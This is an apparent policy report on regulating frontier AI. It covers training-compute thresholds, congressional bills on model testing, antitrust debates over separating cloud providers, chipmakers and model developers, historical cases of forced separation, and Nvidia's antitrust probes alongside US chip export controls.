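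The threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some of the most capable models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June, and it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

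The disclosure also poses a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to plans that would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication could help unmonitored developers. A reply notes that Anthropic said only "most" models, so its largest may still have exceeded 10^26.

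### How defenders reply

Sastry and colleagues anticipated the efficiency problem. They argued that although matching an old model gets cheaper every year, building the best new one still takes more compute than most organizations can get. A company that finds a more efficient method can use the savings to train a better model. So regulators could still find the leading developers by looking for the largest users of compute.

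Anthropic's spending supports this reply. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $4 an hour per H100, the quarter's spending would pay for about 36 training runs of 10^26 operations. Developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers, so a company can use a very large amount even if none of its models crosses the threshold. A rule based on a company's total compute would be harder to avoid than one based on a single run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers divide their compute, which would help regulators apply such a rule.

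This defense works better for overseeing the leaders than for stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities. A model that can help make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models have replaced it. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance may only delay the spread of these capabilities. They want governments to review thresholds at least once a year and to use the delay to build defenses, for example against engineered viruses.

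Governments can't keep lowering compute thresholds without eventually breaking the promise to leave small users alone. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,000 H100s for three months and costs some $28 million. A threshold of 10^24, as in the MAGIC plan, would already affect small users. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute governance would probably become infeasible, as *The Closing Window* warns.

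OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as another measure, as described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers could agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that loss does not capture the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models improve at tasks such as writing code. A cloud provider also can't determine a customer's loss from billing records, so regulators would have to inspect the model or trust its developer.

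### Drafts in Congress on testing and blocking models

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, part of a package unveiled in July 2026, would cover any model that performs well, or could do so after modification, on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. A federal board would design and update the tests. The bill has no compute threshold, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could fall under it if the model was dangerous enough.

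Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, including its weights, for testing at least 21 days before release. The agency could recommend fixes but could not block the release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). By contrast, such testing is voluntary under President Trump's June 2026 executive order. The law firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

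The bill's fines start at $100,000 a day for a company that releases a model without giving the agency access. Three months of fines at that rate would total about $9 million, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. A court would have to impose fines far above the minimum to deter a leading developer.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a stronger bill. As reported in September, it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had not published a text or settled who would run the safety tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including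 SB 53.

Rules based on a model's capabilities track danger more closely than rules based on the number of operations used to train it, but officials have to know that a model exists before they can test it. Warner's bill would create a public registry of frontier models and rely on developers to register them. Officials could use cloud providers' records to look for omissions by asking about any very large training run that had not led to a registered model.

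## The case for leaving the structure of the industry to the market

Some economists and lawyers oppose separation, utility duties and public provision. Most of them accept antitrust cases against companies that have harmed competition, but object to rules based on the assumption that a company will misbehave.

The law professor Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares competition authorities to the police in the film, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He points out that leaders in digital markets often fall. Cisco was the world's most valuable company in March 2000, and Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable until the iPhone arrived in 2007. But some leaders last much longer, such as Amazon, which has led cloud computing since 2006.

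In *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee*, Coniglio (2025), speaking for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said that AI gives no reason for heavy-handed enforcement or fundamental changes to antitrust law. He also rejects the view that fast-moving markets need no antitrust enforcement. He argues that Europe missed the digital revolution partly because of its competition policy, but Europe and the US differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

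Technology companies pay for some of this work, so independent evidence deserves more weight. *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025), by the industry association CCIA, finds strong rivalry in every layer of the AI industry. In another report for CCIA, Prince, Sokol and Zhu (2025) warn that forced breakups can harm consumers, and disclose that all three had recently done paid work for Google.

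### Falling prices and changing leaders

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes some of the best independent evidence. Its price index for language models records a price cut when a better model is offered at the same price. The index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. The number of developers in the OECD's data rose from 9 to 47.

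Frequent changes of leader are better evidence of competition than falling prices, because a monopolist also charges less when its costs fall. The OECD tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. Eight developers now have a model in that group, up from two about three years ago, and models stay there for only a few months.

Users have been slower to switch. ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the US chatbot market in December 2025, against almost 6 percent for Google's Gemini, according to figures Barnett cites. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that keeping big technology companies out of AI could remove an important source of competition for today's leaders. A separation rule could let Google sell Gemini to another company instead of closing it, but the new owner might not have as much money as Google.

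Customers' bills can rise even as prices fall. At $10 per million tokens (pieces of words), a chatbot answer that uses 1,000 tokens costs one cent. If the price falls by 80 percent, to $2, but an AI agent uses 50,000 tokens on a task, the task costs ten cents. The OECD expects agents to increase usage greatly. It also still sees serious risks from concentration in chips and cloud computing.

Barnett thinks chips are becoming more competitive too. He points to AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and the processors that Amazon and Google design, and to a 2025 report that OpenAI had agreed to use Google's chips. These rivals have not stopped Nvidia from earning a 75 percent margin. *Contested Ground* (2025), by the economics consultancy Charles River Associates, found startups investing to catch up with the first movers in AI, but also more concentration in the upstream layers than the downstream ones.

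### Can followers catch up cheaply?

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute the claim that high training costs will leave only a few developers. They argue that leading the field is very expensive, but matching the leader six months later is much cheaper. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, so this position is not limited to people who dismiss AI's dangers.

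Efficiency gains explain part of the difference. A 10^26-operation training run costs about $280 million at $4 per chip-hour. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower could match the result six months later for about $114 million.

The follower can save more by accepting a slightly worse model, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. If using a tenth of the compute raised the model's error by 12 percent, the follower could accept that increase and spend only about $11 million.

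A training run is only part of the cost of entry, however. Goldstein and Salib cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training one model, while Barnett cites an estimate of about $500 million for DeepSeek's development and infrastructure. Following the leading developers costs less than being one of them, but it can still be far too expensive for most startups.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having more users gives a developer a lasting advantage. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which needs good practice environments. Engineers have to build these, and a company can't simply collect them from its users.

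They advise doing "nothing, at least for now" about market power among model developers. Temporary profits give companies a reason to invest in the next model, much as patents reward inventors. Price regulation could remove that reward. Suppose each training run costs $1 billion and half of them fail. A developer then needs $2 billion from each success to break even. If a regulator capped revenue at the cost of the successful run plus 9 percent, the developer would get $1.09 billion and lose money on average. The regulator could include failed runs in the allowed cost, but would then have to decide which failures were reasonable.

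A subsidized public model could also reduce the reward for innovation by taking customers from a private developer that is still recovering its costs. This argument applies to models, but Goldstein and Salib do not analyze chips, clouds or vertical integration, which are the main targets of the separation proposals.

### Cheap Chinese models in American companies

American companies have begun to use Chinese open-weight models that cost far less than the leading American ones. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). These models are not equally capable, but many tasks don't need the best one. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Chinese models.

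On November 20, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the investigation's three main examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the committees' report, businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems.

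Some of these customers could leave easily. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and told investigators it could replace most of them almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Replacing one model built into a larger system would take about six months.

Estimates of how widely American businesses use Chinese models depend on the measure. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* covers only one marketplace for AI models. In July, 6.1 percent of businesses that spent money on AI paid for platforms offering open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Fortune (2026). Spending figures miss some use because companies can download the models for free.

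The House chairmen say Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support and have used fraudulent accounts to copy American models' abilities. If the chairmen are right, subsidies and copying explain some of the low prices. They do not conclude that the market is working well, and they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to support an American alternative. Extending these restrictions to most businesses would remove an important check on American developers' prices.

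Chinese models also put little pressure on cloud companies. Airbnb runs its customized Qwen models on servers in the US, so it needs computing power whichever model it uses.

### Why one company can charge less than two

Economists who defend vertical integration often point to "double marginalization". When two companies with market power in successive layers each add a markup, the final price can be higher than if one company owned both layers.

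Suppose customers will buy Q units of an AI service at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to supply. One company that owns both the cloud and the model earns:

(P − 20) × Q = (80 − Q) × Q

Its profit is highest when it sells 40 units at a price of 60.

Now suppose the cloud and the model belong to separate monopolists. The cloud company charges the developer w for each unit of compute. The developer earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, so it maximizes its profit by selling (100 − w)/2 units. Knowing this, the cloud company earns:

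(w − 20) × (100 − w)/2

The cloud company does best by charging 60. The developer then sells 20 units at 80.

| | One company | Two monopolists |
|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | 60 | 80 |
| Units sold | 40 | 20 |
| Cloud company's profit | – | 800 |
| Developer's profit | – | 400 |
| Total profit | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Separation raises the price by a third and makes both customers and the companies worse off. The developer sells too little because it ignores the profit the cloud company would make on each extra sale.

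According to Barnett, many antitrust scholars presume that vertical integration helps competition, partly because it can remove this double markup. This presumption does not establish how prices changed after governments separated companies.

### Competition, contracts and foreclosure

The extra markup shrinks if either layer is competitive. If many developers compete, they push the final price down to what they pay for compute. The cloud company still charges 60, so customers pay 60, the same as with an integrated monopolist. With three equal developers that each choose how much to sell, customers pay 70. If clouds compete instead, a single developer buys compute for 20 and charges customers 60. Real AI markets have several large clouds and several developers, so the table exaggerates the likely cost of separation.

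Flexible contracts can also remove the extra markup. The cloud company could sell compute for 20 a unit and charge the developer a fixed fee. The developer would then sell 40 units at 60 each. A fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both companies better off than in the table. A nondiscrimination rule that allowed only uniform hourly prices would prohibit the fixed fee, so lawmakers who combine separation with a nondiscrimination rule should allow fixed fees that do not favor particular customers.

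Barnett's main example shows that separate companies can make such arrangements. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied computing power without getting voting control. OpenAI at first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the companies reduced this to a right for Microsoft to be offered OpenAI's computing business first, which Microsoft gave up in October. OpenAI has also signed deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google.

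Barnett warns that blocking partnerships like this one could leave model development to the few companies rich enough to pay for it themselves. This is a good objection to Jayapal's proposed ban on cross-equity stakes, but it is less persuasive against a rule that separates ownership while allowing investments and long contracts.

The double-markup example leaves out foreclosure because it has no rival for an integrated company to exclude. Barnett accepts that foreclosure can be a real danger and discusses the US government's case against Microsoft over Netscape's web browser. Netscape threatened Microsoft's position in operating systems, so Microsoft gave its own browser away with Windows and used restrictive agreements to keep Netscape from reaching users. A cloud company could have a similar reason to weaken a model developer that is building its own cloud, as OpenAI and Anthropic are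 doing.

A company can also shut out rivals by blocking their access to customers. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* considers this risk alongside the loss of chips or computing. Meta, for example, put its AI assistant in WhatsApp and, in October 2025, issued terms that stopped companies whose main service was an AI assistant from using WhatsApp's business platform. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures, and the European Commission and Brazil opened inquiries, according to ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*. Meta says that the platform is for communication between businesses and customers, and that supporting chatbots would take substantial resources.

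ICLE thinks existing antitrust law can handle such conduct. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) expresses less confidence in American law and suggests banning unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. That would be a smaller intervention than separation, though regulators would still have to detect violations.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

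Some critics say safety regulation would create the market power that antimonopoly advocates fear. *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, makes this argument. A license can keep newcomers out if it requires expensive tests, lawyers and security staff. If compliance cost $10 million for every model, it would add less than 4 percent to the cost of a $280 million training run but double the cost of a $10 million run.

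Supporters of licensing reply that governments can exempt small developers. If the rules applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the developer of the $10 million model would pay nothing. The cloud rules that Heim and colleagues proposed would also exempt small customers.

This reply weakens as training gets cheaper and governments have to lower their thresholds. Under Warner's bill, which has no compute threshold, a startup with a sufficiently dangerous model would face the same testing requirement as OpenAI. Supporters can call this fair because the danger does not depend on the developer's size. Governments could still reduce the burden by paying for the tests, particularly if public laboratories had the necessary computing power.

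Licensing can also hurt the leading developers. Frontier developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, according to Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026). If that period lasts six months, a three-week licensing delay takes up about 12 percent of it. The delay also gives competitors time to catch up, especially foreign ones that the license does not cover. A licensing system could therefore protect large developers from startups while weakening their lead over foreign competitors.

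## What earlier separations did to prices and innovation

Splitting cloud companies from model developers could raise prices by adding a second markup, but it could also help rival developers by removing the cloud companies' motive to mistreat them. Economists can't determine from theory alone which effect would be larger, but they have measured some of the results when governments separated companies in other industries.

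### Railroads that kept their coal

In 1906 Congress tried to stop American railroads from competing with the companies that shipped goods on their lines. The commodities clause of the Hepburn Act barred a railroad from carrying goods across state lines if it produced or owned them, or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. The clause mattered most for anthracite, a hard coal from Pennsylvania. In 1905 a handful of railroads carried about four-fifths of the anthracite that reached the market, and they or their subsidiaries had mined 70 to 75 percent of what they carried.

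The clause took effect in May 1908. A year later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it, but ruled that owning stock in a coal company did not give a railroad a legal interest in that company's coal. A railroad could therefore move its mines into a subsidiary and keep carrying the coal. The headline of a newspaper report, *Railroads Cannot Haul Coal to Market from Their Own Coal Mines*, called this "a Big Hole in the Law".

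The Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad used the loophole within months. In *United States v. Delaware, Lackawanna & W. R. Co* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court described how the railroad founded a coal company, paid its own stockholders a dividend large enough to buy the coal company's shares, and supplied the new company's president. The railroad sold its coal to the new company at the mine, mostly for 65 percent of the New York price, and then carried it to market as the new company's property. The court struck down the sales contract because it left the coal company no freedom to compete. But the court allowed the two companies to keep the same stockholders as long as they had separate managements.

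The U.S. Supreme Court later allowed a holding company to own both a railroad and a manufacturer that shipped on it, in *United States v. Elgin, Joliet & Eastern Railway Co* (1936). It kept that rule in *United States v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (1948), unless the holding company controlled the railroad so tightly that the two were effectively one.

Enforcement was weak too. LeDuc (1965) recounts in *Carriers, Courts, and the Commodities Clause* that the railroad regulator considered enforcement the Justice Department's job and refused to hear private complaints. The Pennsylvania Railroad sold its anthracite business in 1917, but the Lehigh Valley Railroad didn't get court approval for its separation plan until 1923, almost 15 years after the clause took effect. The court cases don't show whether coal became cheaper, because the judges were deciding who had a legal interest in it.

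A law that copied this wording for AI would have the same loophole. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could comply by putting its cloud and its model developers into two subsidiaries with different managers. Jayapal's proposed ban on overlapping boards and cross-equity stakes would close much of it. But the ban might not stop the same investors from owning both companies, as they do at first when a company spins off a division and gives the shares to its stockholders.

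### Free patents for Bell's rivals in 1956

The US government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The Defense Department lobbied against the split, and the 1956 settlement, a consent decree, let AT&T keep Western Electric. AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, instead had to license its 7,820 patents for free and stay out of industries other than telecommunications.

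In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) tested whether free patents were enough to spur innovation. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, and compared this with citations to similar patents that the decree did not affect. Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17 percent over the first five years, and citations from startups and individual inventors rose by 32 percent. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore credited the lawsuit with helping the independent chip industry get started.

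The researchers found no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so competitors could use Bell's inventions but could not reach its customers. Open-weight models might have a similarly uneven effect. They help startups build applications, but they don't supply the chips a startup needs to train its own large model.

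### The Bell breakup of 1984

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. In January 1984 they became seven independent regional companies, which had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, examined 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had often filed patents before the lawsuit. They compared patenting there with patenting in closely related fields where Bell had been less active. The two groups followed similar trends until 1982 and then diverged.

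| Measure | Change after the breakup |
|---|---|
| US inventors' patents in Bell's fields | 19% increase, relative to related fields |
| Patents by Bell's successor companies | 24% decrease |
| Highly cited patents by Bell's successors | 37% increase |
| Share of Bell companies' equipment bought from Western Electric | From 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986 |
| US companies making telephone equipment | From 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987 |

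To estimate the changes at Bell itself, the two economists built a comparison company from the patent records of firms such as IBM, Kodak and General Electric. Bell Laboratories, then one of the world's best industrial laboratories, came through the breakup much better than people had feared. Most of the new patents came from other companies that already had experience in related technologies.

The 19 percent estimate is uncertain, with a range of 7 to 31 percent. Patent law also changed in the early 1980s, which could have led companies to file more patents without inventing more. But the increase was 16 percent when software and data patents were excluded, and research spending at other telecommunications companies rose from about 4 to 6 percent of sales.

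The study can't show how much of the increase came from separation and how much from the equal-access duty that accompanied it. But regulators had tried conduct rules on Bell for decades, so separation probably added something. American companies did lose market share to foreign ones. In 1978 the US exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported, but by 1988 its imports exceeded its exports by $2.6 billion. AT&T has since largely reassembled itself through mergers, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026).

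Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase of 15 percent in oil-related patents after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. This evidence is weaker because they had to identify oil technologies from patents filed in the 1930s, which favors fields that had grown in the meantime. Cars were also spreading quickly, which would have encouraged oil-related inventions even without the breakup.

### Gasoline stations without refiners

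Several US states have barred oil refiners from running gasoline stations. Under these "divorcement" laws, refiners could still supply the stations, but independent dealers had to run them and set the prices. Maryland passed the first such law in 1974.

According to a 2007 FTC staff letter, Barron and Umbeck found that Maryland's law raised prices at stations that suppliers had operated. Self-service prices rose by 1.4 to 1.7 cents a gallon and full-service prices by 5 to 7 cents. Those stations also opened for nine fewer hours a week. Michael Vita, a senior FTC economist, found that the laws in six states and Washington, D.C., raised prices by an average of 2.6 cents. His results implied that repealing the laws would benefit consumers by about $112 million a year.

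Blass and Carlton (1999) argue in *The Choice of Organizational Form in Gasoline Retailing* that the bans also discouraged investment. In their data from ten large refiners, annual spending on new stations grew by 153 percent between 1984 and 1987 in states without a ban and fell by 8 percent in states with one.

This comparison depends heavily on the starting year. Maryland's total was unusually high in 1984, which made later spending in the states with bans look low. If the comparison starts in 1985, spending grew by 164 percent in the states with bans and by 84 percent elsewhere. Blass and Carlton also estimate that a national ban would cost $0.6 to $2.1 billion a year, but they call their methods crude. Their paper grew out of a project for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby.

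The best test came when refiners left the retail business voluntarily. *Vertical Disintegration* (Hosken and Taylor, 2020) tracked daily prices in Florida and New Jersey while three refiners sold 675 stations. Prices at those stations rose by about 1.2 cents a gallon relative to stations elsewhere, as the theory of double markups predicts. But prices at independent stations, which buy gasoline from refiners, fell by 1.4 to 1.8 cents relative to stations selling refiners' brands. That fits the theory that integrated refiners had been overcharging the independent stations they competed with, although a stricter comparison confirmed it only in Florida.

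The two effects nearly canceled out. Average prices fell by at most 0.45 cents in Florida and rose by at most 0.08 cents in New Jersey. A legal ban might have worse effects, because companies that choose to separate presumably do so where integration is least useful. Hosken and Taylor also cite Gil's finding that movie tickets became more expensive after the government made film studios sell their theaters.

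### British telephone lines and American banks

Britain tried a milder form of separation. In 2005 BT, the former state telephone monopoly, agreed with the regulator Ofcom to put its local lines into a division called Openreach, with its own managers. BT still owned the lines, but its retail business had to order them through the same systems and at the same prices as competitors. By the end of 2008, competitors had installed their own equipment on more than 5 million lines, up from about 200,000 three years earlier. Separation explains only part of this increase, because line rental also became cheaper.

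The economists Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven compared local areas and found that these competitors improved the quality of broadband but did not increase the number of subscribers once the market had matured. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced compensation to other telecommunications companies for late installations. That year BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company, though BT still owns it.

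The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated deposit-taking banks from investment banks, which sell stocks and bonds for companies. Supporters feared that a bank would sell the public a struggling company's bonds so that the company could repay the bank's loans. The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested this fear by pairing similar securities issued before the law. Those sold by banks' affiliates defaulted less often than those sold by independent investment banks, so banks do not seem to have misled investors systematically.

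The separation eroded long before Congress repealed it in 1999. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banking groups own firms that earned up to 5 percent of their revenue from otherwise forbidden securities business, and it gradually raised the limit to 25 percent. People still argue about whether repeal contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Lehman Brothers was an independent investment bank, which the old law allowed, while Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, combined commercial and investment banking.

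### Why some separations worked better

| Case | Technology or products | Boundary | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads and coal | Stable | Unclear because of stock ownership | Weak | Railroads evaded the law for years |
| Bell, 1984 | Changing quickly | Clear | Strong | More invention, especially by other companies |
| Gasoline stations | Stable | Clear | Easy | Slightly higher prices in most studies |
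| BT | Stable lines, faster equipment | Clear | Strong | More competitors on BT's lines |
| Banks | Changing | Increasingly blurred | Weakened over time | Banks returned to the securities business before repeal |

Five cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that a clear boundary and a strong regulator matter more than stable technology. Telephone companies were replacing their old switches with digital ones when Bell broke up, but it was still easy to identify where long-distance carriers connected to the local network, so regulators could enforce equal access there.

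The gasoline laws show that a clear, enforceable separation can still fail to help customers. Drivers could choose among many stations, so there was little foreclosure to prevent. By contrast, Bell's local companies controlled more than 85 percent of local telephone service, and a long-distance carrier could not reach their customers if they refused to connect it.

### How AI compares

AI technology changes much faster than railroads or telephone lines did, and companies increasingly design chips and models together. Google can plan a new TPU around the models its researchers expect to train on it, and adapt those models to the chip's memory and speed. New chip generations now arrive about once a year, so a delay in sharing plans could waste much of a chip's useful life.

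Separate companies can share plans under contract, as OpenAI does with Broadcom for OpenAI's own chip. The Bell breakup also supports Narechania and Sitaraman's view that regulation can work while products change. But Bell's history is more encouraging for separating model developers from cloud providers than for separating them from chipmakers, because developers already rent chips from cloud providers by the hour under fairly standard arrangements, whereas adapting a model to a new chip can take months of joint engineering.

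The boundary between clouds and models is less clear than the one between local and long-distance calls. Suppose Amazon runs another company's open-weight model on its own machines and charges customers for each token. Lawmakers would have to decide whether Amazon is selling compute, which it could keep doing, or a model service, which it might have to give up. If regulators allowed small exceptions and then widened them, AI separation could erode as Glass-Steagall did.

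The US also has no compute regulator as experienced as the telephone regulators. Brookings wants an independent expert agency that would first require fair access to compute and models and then oversee how companies use them.

Finally, no cloud company dominates its market as Bell dominated local telephone service. Separation would probably bring smaller gains than the Bell breakup did, unless switching clouds is so expensive that customers are stuck with their provider.

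### Evidence that would help decide

The most useful evidence would be the terms that cloud companies gave model developers before and after they launched competing models. Amazon, for example, introduced its Nova models in December 2024. A regulator could compare how long AWS made model developers and other large customers wait for new chips. These numbers are invented:

| Average wait for new chips | Before launch | After launch | Change |
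|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | 30 days | 50 days | +20 days |
| Other large customers | 30 days | 42 days | +12 days |

A general shortage would lengthen everyone's wait, so only the extra eight days may be a sign of favoritism. The regulator should then make the same comparison at a cloud company without its own models. If developers' waits also grew by an extra eight days there, the more likely cause would be their demand for the newest chips.

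The regulator could do the same with prices, repair times and limits on capacity. It would need legal power to see private contracts, because large customers rarely pay the published price. It should also look separately at developers the cloud company has invested in. Amazon, for instance, owns part of Anthropic, so it has a reason to treat Anthropic better than other developers.

Evidence of favoritism alone would not justify separation, because splitting the companies could also make AI more expensive. Google's sales of TPUs to outside developers offer a way to estimate that cost. If those developers can train similar models on TPUs almost as cheaply as Google's own team, the benefits of designing chips and models together do not depend much on common ownership. If they need 30 percent more chip-hours even after a year of practice and full technical support, separation could be expensive.

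Europe may provide evidence on whether rules milder than separation are enough. The EU's new switching duties will apply to AWS and Azure but not to Google's cloud. If developers start leaving AWS and Azure more easily, and Amazon and Microsoft respond by offering them better terms than Google does, there would be less reason to break the companies up. If developers can leave but still get worse service than the cloud companies' own model teams, the case for separation would be stronger.

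## Would antitrust action against Nvidia weaken control over AI chips?

Nvidia's dominance in AI accelerators makes it an obvious target for antitrust enforcers, but American controls on AI chips also depend on it more than on any other company. The US Justice Department has antitrust lawyers investigating Nvidia and prosecutors who need Nvidia's help to catch people who smuggle chips to China.

### The cases against Nvidia

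The Justice Department's antitrust investigation began under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and its sales methods, including whether it pressured buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Pressure could mean, for example, delivering late to a cloud company that also buys chips from AMD. The investigation was still open in mid-November 2026. There was no sign then that the department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (DoNews, 2026), which summarizes Semafor's reporting.

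In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to the technology of Groq, a startup that designs chips for running finished models. It also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives, but did not buy the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department began asking soon afterwards whether Nvidia had chosen this structure to avoid a merger review, and has sent it a formal request for information. To win, the department would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. It could seek fines, but it is unlikely to undo the deal. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs.

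Reports differ on the price. Stan gives $20 billion, which came from a Groq investor who spoke to CNBC when the news broke. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives a later figure of $17 billion, which is probably closer to what Nvidia agreed to pay. Both figures are more than a hundred times the size at which US law generally requires companies to report a merger, so the difference does not affect the case.

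In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models and data, for $12.93 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an important distribution channel for AI and a way to hurt its rivals. Hugging Face could, for instance, make models easier to run on Nvidia's chips than on AMD's. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and says it will work with other companies' chips and clouds, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department still has time to sue. Nvidia is also in talks to take over Reflection AI, a developer of open models, or to invest more in it.

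French competition officials searched Nvidia's offices in 2023. The next year they published a study that raised concerns about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA programming system and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies. Their investigation was still open in late October 2026.

An antitrust order can conflict with chip controls, as China's case against Nvidia shows. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, in 2020, China's market regulator approved the purchase on the conditions that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and nondiscriminatory terms and not make them buy chips and networking equipment together. In 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. The Chinese regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken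 the conditions. That November the White House said China had agreed to end its antitrust cases against American chip companies.

### What chip controls need from Nvidia

Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules score a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

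An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000, well above the 4,800 at which the license requirement starts. Nvidia, as the seller, handles much of the compliance work. It has to determine which of its chips exceed the limit, check buyers against government lists, apply for licenses and keep records of its sales.

Prosecutors are now using those records. They have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in smuggling investigations, not as a target, according to *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) reports the same.

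One investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner that recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the controls on China. At $30,000 each, that would buy as many as 440,000 accelerators, less whatever went to servers and networking. About 7 percent of those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

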